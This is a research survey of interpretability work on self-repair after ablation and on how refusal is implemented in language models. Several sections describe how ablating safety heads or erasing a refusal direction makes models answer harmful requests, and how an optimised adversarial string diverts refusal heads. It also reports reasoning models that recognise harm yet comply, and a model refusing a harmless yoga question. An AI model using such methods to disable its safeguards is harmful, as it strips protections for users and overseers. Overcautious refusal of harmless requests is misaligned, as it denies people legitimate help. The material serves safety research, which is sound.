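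Let $E$ be a later component's contribution to the correct answer, positive if the component supports that answer and negative if it opposes it. The proposed law is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the neuron's signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the signal affects that contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay.

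A counterweight with an own value of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −3 contributes −2 at dose 1, 1 at dose 0 and 4 at dose −1. Someone who measured it only before and after an ablation would see it change from lowering the answer's score to raising it, and might conclude that a backup had switched on, even though the counterweight followed the same rule throughout.

### True and false statements

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false version that differed only in the fact asserted, such as a landmark placed in the wrong city. For each model, the team kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. The score was the average logit of the correct verdict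 words minus that of the wrong ones.

The team studied "directions". A direction is a neuron, or one part of a head's or MLP layer's output, that always writes the same vector to the residual stream and varies only in strength. The team chose directions that strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false" or "fake". One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the other version of the statement cut the score by 53% to 57%.

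To measure a later direction's contribution, the team first set the core to a chosen dose. They then replaced the direction's activation with its value on the other version, where the core had received the mirror-image dose, and counted the resulting loss in the score as the direction's contribution.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 followed the law by the team's criterion, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The strongest counterweight in Qwen contributed −5.7 in the intact model, summed over true and false statements. At dose −1 it contributed −1.0, so it still opposed the correct answer, but much less strongly. It supported the correct answer only at doses beyond −1, which push the core past its value on either statement, and its contribution reached 8.7 at the most extreme dose.

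The team fitted each line at doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance (R²) in the new measurements in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. The predictions were this accurate only when true and false statements had separate own values. With a single value for both, the Mistral predictions were worse than guessing each direction's average.

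The same kind of response appeared in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create it. Many of the directions also responded when the team disrupted the verdict with a learned perturbation instead of a swap.

### What the line does and does not establish

The figure of 68 out of 81 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it sounds, because a direction qualified if its slope differed reliably from zero, however badly the line fitted. The held-out doses also lay between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points gave about a sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter. The curvature was small, so a line is a good approximation between doses −1 and 1. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off and the line usually failed.

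Averaging could also make abrupt changes look gradual. If a component switched on at a different dose for each statement, its average over hundreds of statements could still rise smoothly.

The word "counterweight" can also mislead, because it describes only the slope. According to the fitted values, 11 of the 52 counterweights supported the correct answer in the intact model, some only barely. These 11 would have supported it more without the core's signal. Sign changes were also less common within the normal range than the invented example suggests. Of the 53 sign changes the team could compare with the fitted lines, 32 lay beyond dose −1.

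The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about language models in general, because the team studied only directions with readable vocabulary. The factual experiments also covered only one task and one answer token. The search would have missed components that affect the verdict without directly promoting words like "true".

Ahmad and colleagues looked for independent evidence in the weights. For each direction, they calculated how closely the vector the core writes aligns with the weights the direction uses to read the residual stream. Across models, this alignment correlated with the size of $\gamma$ at 0.55 to 0.82. But it correlated about as well, at 0.68 to 0.86, with the size of the direction's effect in the intact model, which includes $\gamma$ because the law gives it as own plus $\gamma$. The alignment may therefore identify directions that matter to the verdict generally,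 and it cannot be used to distinguish counterweights from relays.

Some evidence also points against simple linear coupling. In Mistral, disturbing both core neurons together at low doses changed the later directions more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each neuron alone. Independent linear couplings would have produced a change equal to that sum. The team attributes the excess to signal that the second neuron still carried when only the first was disturbed.

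### Why ablation methods can disagree

An experimenter who ablates a component chooses the replacement value but usually not the dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false version, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation on the true statement then gives a dose of −2, twice as far past the midpoint as a full swap. Mean ablation gives 0 if the mean is taken over equal numbers of true and false statements. Resample ablation gives 1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement.

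For the invented counterweight, the law predicts a contribution of 7 after zero ablation, 1 after mean ablation, and either −2 or 4 after resample ablation. The apparent repair would therefore depend on which of these standard methods removed the neuron, and it could differ even between two resample ablations.

On the false statement, however, zero ablation gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal, and the predicted contribution is −5. The average of 7 and −5 is 1, which matches mean ablation, and so does the average of −2 and 4. If the law were exactly linear, the methods would give different results on individual statements but the same average over a balanced set. In practice their averages can also differ, because data sets may be unbalanced and many doses fall outside the range where the law is linear.

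Mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value on some pairs. This happens when a neuron barely distinguishes the two statements, because the formula then divides by a very small contrast. Two name movers in GPT-2 small had the same problem. Their median doses under mean ablation were close to 0, but doses fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

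The cancellation also limits ordinary ablation. A replacement value that does not depend on the statement can remove a counterweight's response to the core but, under the linear law, cannot reverse it. The reversals in the factual experiments came from swaps, which pushed true and false statements in opposite directions.

### The name-completion heads

Ahmad and colleagues applied doses to two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small to test the law on a circuit that others had mapped. They measured ten heads in later layers, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Seven heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The team labels five of them backup name movers, and the other two were the third name mover and the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues had studied.

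The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the steepest backup head. This agrees with the earlier finding that weaker suppression accounts for much of the repair. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response.

The tenth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. When the team held the copy-suppression head at its value from the exchanged prompt, the curve became nearly straight, so the tenth head had apparently been receiving much of the name movers' signal through the copy-suppression head. This explanation is plausible, but the team added the second intervention only after the simpler law had failed.

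The count of seven depends on the analysis. With different reference values, all ten heads qualified. When the team left the intact model's measurements out of the fit, two of the seven no longer qualified, and one head that the name movers cannot influence qualified.

### Three estimates of LayerNorm's share

Rescaling by LayerNorm could produce apparent repair without either a dormant backup or a counterweight. Three studies have estimated its importance, with results that look contradictory:

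| Study | Intervention | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads on ordinary text | Share of a head's direct effect offset by LayerNorm | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of three name movers | Growth in the backups' effect with LayerNorm's divisors frozen | About 80% remains |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swaps of core neurons in three models | Share of the change in one counterweight per model due to the final rescaling | At most 4.5% |

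The percentages have different denominators because Rushing and Nanda divided by the removed head's effect, while Gong and colleagues measured growth in the effects of the surviving heads. Gong and colleagues' score squares those effects, so for a head with little effect in the intact model, a 20% lower score means an effect only about 10% smaller. Freezing the divisors also reduced the scores of other heads, which made the backups easier to find.

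The interventions also differ. Deleting an output usually shortens the residual stream, and rescaling then offsets the deletion by enlarging the remaining contributions. A swap replaces the output with one that points towards the other answer, so the stream need not shrink. For true statements in Qwen, the largest swaps lengthened the stream enough to shrink every other contribution by 11%. Ahmad and colleagues therefore say that their 4.5% limit does not apply to deletions, which means it does not refute the 30% estimate.

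Their results rule out rescaling as the main cause of the changes they observed. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it cannot turn opposition into support. It would also have to multiply the strongest Qwen counterweight's contribution by about 0.18 to change it from −5.7 to −1.0, but the measured factors at that dose were 0.996 for true statements and 1.024 for false ones.

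### Standing opposition or dormant backup

The two accounts overlap more than their names suggest. All three of these invented components contribute 3 more after an ablation that takes the core from dose 1 to dose 0:

| Component | Dose 1 (intact) | Dose ½ | Dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the answer (own 1, γ −3) | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Silent in the intact model (own 3, γ −3) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Switches on below dose ¼ | 0 | 0 | 3 |

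The second component is dormant in Gong and colleagues' sense, because it contributes nothing in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, because its contribution changes steadily with the dose. A dormant backup can therefore have a perfectly linear response to the dose. Only the third component is what Ahmad and colleagues call "genuine gating", and they accept that finding such a component would contradict their account in that setting. They do not claim to have ruled out gating in other settings.

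The documented backups in GPT-2 small match neither label well. As a group, they already help the intact model, and removing the name movers raises their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. If removal counts as dose 0, both values fit a line with an own value of 1.68 and a $\gamma$ of −1.11, but they also fit a switch that is already partly on in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues also found that removing more of the name movers made the backups respond more strongly. A graded rule predicts this pattern, although a set of switches with different thresholds could also produce it. On present evidence, "partly active and held back by the name movers" describes these heads better than "dormant" or "opposing".

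Three measurements on the same component would distinguish these possibilities. Removing it from the intact model shows whether it normally works against the answer, has no effect or already supports it. Lowering the dose slightly from 1, and examining each prompt separately, shows whether the component responds gradually or only past a threshold. Measuring its contribution at dose 0 shows whether it can support the answer without the core's signal.

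By the third measurement, which matters most for functional redundancy, the strongest counterweight in each of the four larger models is not redundant. All four have negative own values, so they still oppose the correct verdict when the core's signal is neutral, though less than before. They make the core look less important in an ablation, but they are not spare copies of it. The backup name movers, by contrast, supply the answer when the main heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that refusal also partly recovers after an ablation because existing opposition weakens, but they did not test this.

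## Safety heads in Llama-2 and later models

Name completion and true-or-false judgements have one right answer, so researchers can measure a head's effect on them with a few logits. Refusal is harder to score because a model can decline in many ways and may switch between refusing and complying partway through an answer. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed case that refusal depends on very few heads in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They studied Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, two chat models built on the same base model.

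### Scoring heads by their effect on refusal

The team's first score measures how much ablating head $h$ changes the model's output on a harmful request $q$. Let $p$ be the intact model's probabilities for the next token $v$, and $p_{\setminus h}$ the probabilities after the ablation. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

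$$\text{score}(q,h) = \sum_v p(v \mid q)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid q)}{p_{\setminus h}(v \mid q)}.$$

Suppose the model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 and some other answer with probability 0.05. If an ablation changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, the score is about 0.001. If it changes them to 0.5 each, the score is 0.49.

Any change raises the score, even one from a refusal to nonsense. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that refusals of different requests are so similar that a departure from them probably means a shift towards compliance.

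A second score covers a whole set of harmful requests. The team found the main directions in which the model's final-layer activations varied across the set, then measured the angles between the directions found before an ablation and those found after it. To find a group of heads, they ablated the highest-scoring head, rescored the rest with it still ablated, added the next highest, and stopped at about five heads. Because each step after the first scores heads with others already ablated, the search could find a backup that single ablations miss. Unlike conditional co-ablation, it does not subtract a head's effect in the intact model, so it cannot distinguish a backup from a head that already mattered before any ablation.

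### One head in Llama-2

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disrupting the highest-scoring head raised the average rate over three sets of requests from 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers chose that head separately for each request, but disrupting a single head chosen for a whole set raised the rate about as much. In Vicuna, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Disrupting safety heads in Llama-2 had little effect on five general tests of comprehension and reasoning, so a general breakdown of the model does not explain its higher attack success rate.

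Zhou and colleagues also disrupted each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn. Most had a negligible effect on refusal, and the few that mattered were the same for two sets of requests. Disrupting groups of about three heads damaged refusal most. With larger groups, the model often produced meaningless text, which the team counted as a failed attack.

These rates come from a keyword test. An answer counted as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, was reasonably long and did not repeat itself. A vague or useless answer could therefore count as harmful. The list included ordinary words such as "However" and "illegal", so the test must have missed some harmful answers too.

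The main experiments also left out Llama-2's official prompt format and its system prompt, the standing instruction that normally precedes a conversation. With both in place, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, and disrupting a safety head raised the fraction answered to a little over 0.3. This effect was apparently about half as large as in the main experiments.

### Flattening a head or shrinking its output

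The figures above come from one of two ablation methods, and the second gave very different results. At position $i$, a head outputs a weighted average of vectors $v_j$ from the positions so far:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Zhou and colleagues either flattened the head's attention, making every weight $a_{ij}$ equal to $1/i$, or shrank its output almost to zero. Garg and Beck also flattened attention to disable heads in their number-sequence models, where it did little harm. Shrinking the output is practically the same as zero ablation.

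With heads chosen for a whole set of requests, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-chat changed as follows:

| Method | Requests | One head | Three heads | Five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | MaliciousInstruct | +0.63 | +0.72 | +0.66 |
| Flattening | JailbreakBench | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| Shrinking | MaliciousInstruct | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Shrinking | JailbreakBench | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

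The two methods' top ten heads also overlapped very little. The heads that flattening identified varied less from one set of requests to another.

Flattening also had a larger effect than shrinking when the team forced Llama-2 to begin a harmful answer and checked whether it corrected itself. The intact model continued the harmful answer in 35–47% of cases, depending on the set of requests. Flattening raised this range to 68–76%, while shrinking raised it only to 40–51%.

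In Vicuna the difference was smaller and less consistent. Averaged over groups of one to five heads, flattening added 0.33 to the attack success rate on JailbreakBench and shrinking added 0.08. On MaliciousInstruct, shrinking added slightly more than flattening (0.13 against 0.11). The larger, more consistent difference is therefore specific to one model and does not fully hold even in Vicuna, which has the same base.

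### Redundancy or a misleading signal

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by extracting crucial information from a request, which a head with flat attention cannot do. They attribute the weak effect of shrinking to redundancy. Because language models have many spare parameters, a head's influence may persist after its removal, and an experimenter may wrongly judge the head unimportant.

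Redundancy can explain why shrinking a head's output had no effect, but it does not on its own explain why flattening its attention had such a large one. Shrinking removes everything a head contributes, including the effect of attending to some words more than others, while flattening removes only that effect. If other heads can make up for the larger loss, they should be able to make up for the smaller one.

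Alternatively, flattening may add something harmful, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 1, and heads A and B each add 2. Shrinking A leaves a score of 2, and the model still refuses. If flattening makes A contribute −2, the total is 0 and the model doesn't refuse, although B is working normally. An experimenter would conclude that refusal depended on A, when the model would have refused without it. Llama-2's most important safety head is in an early layer, so nearly the whole network would receive the misleading signal. Under Ahmad and colleagues' dose account, shrinking and flattening may simply be different doses.

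Redundancy could still explain these results. In GPT-2 small, some part of the name movers' output suppresses the backup heads. If a flattened safety head still suppresses its own backup in this way, the backup would stay inactive and refusal would fail. Shrinking the head would remove the suppressing signal and activate the backup. Flattening would then be the more revealing test, because it disables the main head without triggering a replacement. Zhou and colleagues did not look for a backup head that behaves this way.

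Their results for individual requests give redundancy some support. When the team chose heads separately for each request, shrinking one head raised the attack success rate by 0.07 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.03 on JailbreakBench. Shrinking three raised it by 0.32 and 0.41. If the second and third heads mattered no more than the first and their effects simply added up, the increases would be at most 0.21 and 0.09. But each request is scored as either a success or a failure, so three heads that each weaken refusal a little could together make many more attacks succeed, even if none of them duplicates another.

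The team seems to have applied each method to the heads that method ranked highest, so the two halves of the table probably describe different heads. Shrinking the heads that flattening identified would help to decide between the readings above, because it would show whether refusal needs those heads at all. If refusal survived, the damage from flattening would have to come from the altered output, either directly or by suppressing backup heads. Without that experiment, the rise from 0.04 to 0.64 shows that one malfunctioning head can break refusal in Llama-2, but it is much weaker evidence that refusal depends on that head.

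### What the base model's attention contributes

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether safety training had created these heads. They replaced the aligned model's attention weights with the base model's and left its other weights unchanged. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the aligned model. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna shared many of their highest-scoring safety heads, whichever ablation method the team used. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining.

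On this view, pretraining produces heads that pick out the relevant parts of a request, and fine-tuning trains other components, presumably the MLP layers, to turn that information into a refusal. This would explain why disrupting a head can break refusal even though safety training hardly needed to change that head. The base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B also refused nearly all harmful requests when the prompt contained safety instructions and a few example answers, so their pretrained attention was evidently good enough to recognise a harmful request.

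The hybrid still had the aligned model's MLP weights, so the experiment does not show that pretraining alone makes a model refuse. It also does not show that fine-tuning left attention unimportant. The changes to attention and to the MLP layers might each be enough for refusal, in which case undoing only one would have little effect. The reverse hybrid, with aligned attention and base MLP layers, would test this.

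Measurements on OLMo-3-7B, a newer model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, suggest a similar division between recognising harm and refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the directions separating moral from neutral text were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining. But the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, where 1 would mean an identical direction, so most of it appeared after pretraining.

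### Single heads and groups in later studies

Later tests of single heads have produced mostly negative results. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, zeroed each head of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B separately, and none of these removals lowered its refusal rate. This is consistent with the Llama-2 results, because zeroing a head is close to shrinking it, which also had almost no effect in Llama-2.

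*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used a form of resample ablation, replacing one head's output on a refused prompt with the same head's output on a prompt the model had answered. The strongest heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. None of the 15 heads reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones. The study infers that refusal depends on circuits spread over many layers.

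That is plausible, but ten cases is a small sample. A head that reversed a quarter of such refusals would still reverse none of the ten about 6% of the time. The replacement also affected only the last token position, so later layers could still use anything the head had written at earlier positions.

Removing groups of heads has clearer effects. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Reasoning was switched off, leaving the reasoning section empty. Some heads attended strongly to that empty section when the request was harmful. Removing them lowered refusal more than removing random heads did, as measured by a classifier applied to the model's internal state.

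In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) studied how such groups interact in six models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a harmful word. "Detection heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attended more to the harmful word than to its harmless substitute. "Refusal heads" wrote along the refusal direction while the model was answering. As the team zeroed more heads, from 1% to 5% of the total, starting with the strongest detection heads, the refusal heads' output fell steadily. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. In this experiment the team measured the refusal heads' output, not how often the models stopped refusing.

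They then swapped the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and harmless prompts. In five of the six models, inserting the harmless outputs into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' activity, and inserting the harmful outputs into the harmless run closed 39% to 71%. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. Chu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's path from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads.

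The second figure is larger in every model. If the detection heads and the rest of the network added their signals, the two figures would be equal. An OR gate would produce this difference, because one input can create a signal but removing that input does not abolish it. Chu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and other non-linear responses could produce a similar difference. Still, it is the most direct sign in these studies that refusal has some functional redundancy at the level of heads. It also suggests that ablation alone would understate what the detection heads can do.

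Reblitz-Richardson measured how widely the writing of the refusal signal is distributed in OLMo-3-7B. The strongest head supplied 11.7% of what the heads wrote specifically along the refusal direction, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP layers wrote 38% of the whole signal. These figures measure direct contributions, so they show that many heads take part but miss any head that matters only because later heads use its output. Because they don't come from ablations, they also don't show whether the other heads could compensate if the strongest were removed.

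That last limitation helps explain why studies disagree about where safety heads are. Zhou and colleagues found their most important head in an early layer, and the heads in *When Thinking Backfires* were also mostly in lower layers. Huang and colleagues' later score measures how strongly a head's output points along the refusal direction, so it too could miss heads that only help recognise harm. *ASGuard* (2025) reran Zhou and colleagues' group search and found safety heads in both early and late layers, although it counted every head with a score above zero. Early heads that help recognise harm and late heads that write the refusal could both qualify as safety heads, depending on the measure.

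### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads suppress refusal, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small suppress the correct name. One of the ten strongest writers in OLMo-3-7B was such a head. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that these heads can determine whether a reasoning model refuses.

They trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the model's internal state at each token, how likely the model was to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate rose to about the level of well-aligned models while the model reasoned about a harmful request, and stayed there. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the reasoning. The models had apparently recognised the request as harmful but answered it anyway. When the team cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models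 refused more often.

To find the cause of the drop, the team ran the classifier separately on each head's output at the point where the drop occurred. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Ablating them made the models safer. Before ablation, two small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to about 32% of JailbreakBench requests. With 3% of heads ablated, the attack success rate in poorly aligned models fell below 10%.

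Yin and colleagues give self-repair as one reason why ablation fell short of the best possible result. Other components might take over the suppression once these heads are removed, and this redundancy would preserve the fault. They did not measure self-repair, and the remaining harmful answers may have other causes. They also could not test removing many more heads on written answers, because the text might have become incoherent. For practical use they preferred fine-tuning. Training on 700 examples chosen for the size of the drop brought the two models' rates on JailbreakBench to 3% and 5%.

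*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) describes a second case, involving question format. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B refused many questions when it had to answer in its own words, but almost none when it had to choose a letter. When choosing a letter, it was about as accurate on the questions it would otherwise refuse as on the rest.

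The team ablated the ten heads that most strongly promoted the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a typical first token of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, unlike the two methods used in Llama-2. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little.

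The ablation seems to have increased refusal in particular. The refusal token's probability had to rise somewhat because the correct letter lost probability, but if every other token had gained in proportion, the refusal token would have reached only about 0.012. The effect was small, because the correct letter remained about 13 times as likely as the start of a refusal. The effect was even weaker in Qwen3-8B. Either these ten heads are only part of what suppresses refusal, or other components continued to promote the letter after the heads were removed.

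## Refusal that has several directions but can fail at one

However many heads take part in refusal, they may all write to the same direction in the residual stream. Take again the toy model in which ten heads each add 1 to a refusal score, and suppose they all write along one vector $\hat r$ of length 1. If $x$ is the stream and $a_h$ the output of head $h$, the score is

$$s = \hat r^{\top}x = \sum_{h=1}^{10}\hat r^{\top}a_h = 10.$$

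Losing one head lowers $s$ by 10%, to 9. Erasing the stream's component along $\hat r$ lowers it to 0, even though all ten heads still work.

Backup heads do not protect against the second kind of loss. If the remaining heads wrote twice as much, or an eleventh head became active, the extra output would lie along the same direction and be removed with the rest. Refusal could survive only if some component wrote to a different direction and later layers could produce a refusal from that direction alone.

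### The removal and addition tests

Arditi and colleagues argued that real chat models have such a direction. They studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed a set of candidate directions and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

The researchers first erased the refusal direction from the whole residual stream and gave each model 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but largely stopped refusing once the direction was removed. The researchers then added the direction while the models read 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of knowledge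 and mathematics, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently.

Removing the refusal direction was much less effective in Llama 2 when the model had the developer's default system prompt. With the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 23% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 80% without it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4% and 63%. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. Something besides the one direction apparently sustained refusal in Llama 2, but the team did not identify it.

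The two tests show that removing this direction is enough to disable refusal and that adding it is enough to cause it, but they don't rule out other directions that would pass the same tests. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, and they leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger".

### What writes to the direction

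In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the user's request. When the team appended a string optimised to prevent refusal, the heads attended to the string instead, and their output along the direction fell sharply. Having eight heads did not help, because the same string affected them all.

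Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured how many components the direction must be erased from before refusal fails. In four models, they erased it from the outputs of selected attention and MLP blocks. Erasing it from 28% to 48% of the blocks that could contribute had 88% to 101% of the effect of erasing it from the residual stream. These sets always contained more MLP blocks than attention blocks, although attention supplied most of the signal that separated harmful from harmless requests. Each attention block contains many heads, so the percentages give little indication of how many heads are involved.

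The team then erased the direction only from the blocks outside each set. This had almost no effect in Gemma 2 and Phi-4-mini, with attack success rates of 1.6% and 3.3%, but the rates were 17.8% in a Mistral model and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. Siu and colleagues suggest that the last two models encode refusal more redundantly. The result can also be read as a sign of less redundancy, because if the blocks inside and outside the set could replace each other, refusal would survive when either group lost the direction. In Qwen3-4B, refusal often failed whichever group lost it, so on some requests refusal seems to have depended on both.

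A model can have a refusal direction without having attention heads. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary that it updates at every token. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) removed its refusal direction, which raised the attack success rate from 10.5% to 41.5%. In the same test, the rate for Llama 3.1 rose from 2.5% to about 51%.

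They also rotated the direction from Llama 3.1 into Falcon-Mamba's activation space, using a rotation fitted to both models' activations on the same prompts. Removing the rotated direction raised the rate to 44%, while removing a random direction left it at 9%. The two models therefore seem to represent refusal similarly, even though they move information between tokens differently.

Zamba2 has both attention and state-space blocks. Removing a direction carried over from Llama from the state-space outputs raised the model's attack success rate from 8.9% to 93.3%, while removing it from the attention outputs raised the rate only to 16.7%. A search for safety heads in this model would therefore miss most of what sustains refusal.

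### Refusal cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether other directions would pass the removal and addition tests. They used gradient descent to search for vectors that met two conditions. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

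They found whole regions of such vectors, which they call refusal cones. An $N$-dimensional cone contains every mixture of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$ with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Bigl\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Bigr\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

The team found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions to a cone, more of the directions they sampled from it worked poorly, but larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

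Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Erasing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers are non-linear and may use the erased direction to compute the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are "representationally independent" if removing either one does not change how strongly the activations express the other. At every layer $l$ considered,

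$$\cos\bigl(x^{(l)},\lambda\bigr)=\cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{\setminus\mu},\lambda\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\bigl(x^{(l)},\mu\bigr)=\cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{\setminus\lambda},\mu\bigr),$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\setminus\mu}$ is the stream after the removal of $\mu$ from every layer up to that point.

Several directions came close to meeting this criterion and still affected refusal more than random directions did, though each further direction had a weaker effect than the ones before. Removing several together from a small Gemma model did more damage than removing one, and removing four did more than removing the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. However, they trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that these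 shared targets may have kept the directions from being fully distinct.

Mechanisms can be independent without being redundant. This search was badly suited to finding redundancy because it looked for directions whose removal alone breaks refusal. If another direction could fully take over, removing the first would not break refusal, and the search would reject the first. The independence criterion also excludes backups, since a backup direction would become stronger when the main one was removed. The independent directions behave more like the inputs to an ADDER gate, each supplying part of the signal.

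### Larger models that survive the loss of one direction

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) provides better evidence for redundancy, from reasoning models in the Qwen3 family. Removing a single direction disabled much of the refusal in the two smaller models. It had little effect in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, whichever of several methods was used to find the direction. Removing several directions disabled most refusals in the 8-billion-parameter model but few in the 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the secondary directions but not the main one was much less effective.

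In the 8-billion-parameter model, refusal mostly survived the removal of its main direction but failed when other directions were also removed, which is the pattern functional redundancy would produce. The addition test complicates this reading because only the main direction reliably made the model refuse harmless requests. The second direction did so on some requests but soon made the output incoherent, and the others had no clear effect. The secondary directions may help sustain a refusal that they could not start on their own.

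Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues disabled most refusals in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model using one direction. Winninger's results come mainly from one model family, and the largest model lost some general ability after the removals. Winninger considers measurement the main problem, because the scores depend on which answers another language model judges harmful.

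### A shared core under different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refused requests in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories include hate speech, requests too vague to answer, tasks the model cannot perform and questions that treat it as a person. In Gemma 2, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

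Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in their wording. For example, the direction from vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction from questions about the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human.

Removing the directions showed that they have much in common. On a pool of harmful prompts that Gemma 2 normally refused, removing any one category's direction reversed at most 14% of the refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%. Removing the mixed direction reversed 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen, although removing one single-category direction in Qwen reversed 74%.

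A simple model shows how a mixture can do so much more than its parts. Let each category's direction be $r_k = c + s_k$, where $c$ is common to all categories and $s_k$ belongs to one. If all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, any two category directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what the team measured. Take a prompt from category $j$, whose activation is $c + s_j$. Removing the direction of another category $k$ leaves

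$$\tfrac12 c + s_j - \tfrac12 s_k,$$

so half of the common part survives. Averaging the 11 directions gives $\bar r = c + \tfrac{1}{11}\sum_k s_k$, in which the category-specific parts are diluted. Removing $\bar r$ from the same activation leaves $s_j - \tfrac{1}{11}\sum_k s_k$, with no common part at all. The 11 directions can thus look like 11 mechanisms and still fail together.

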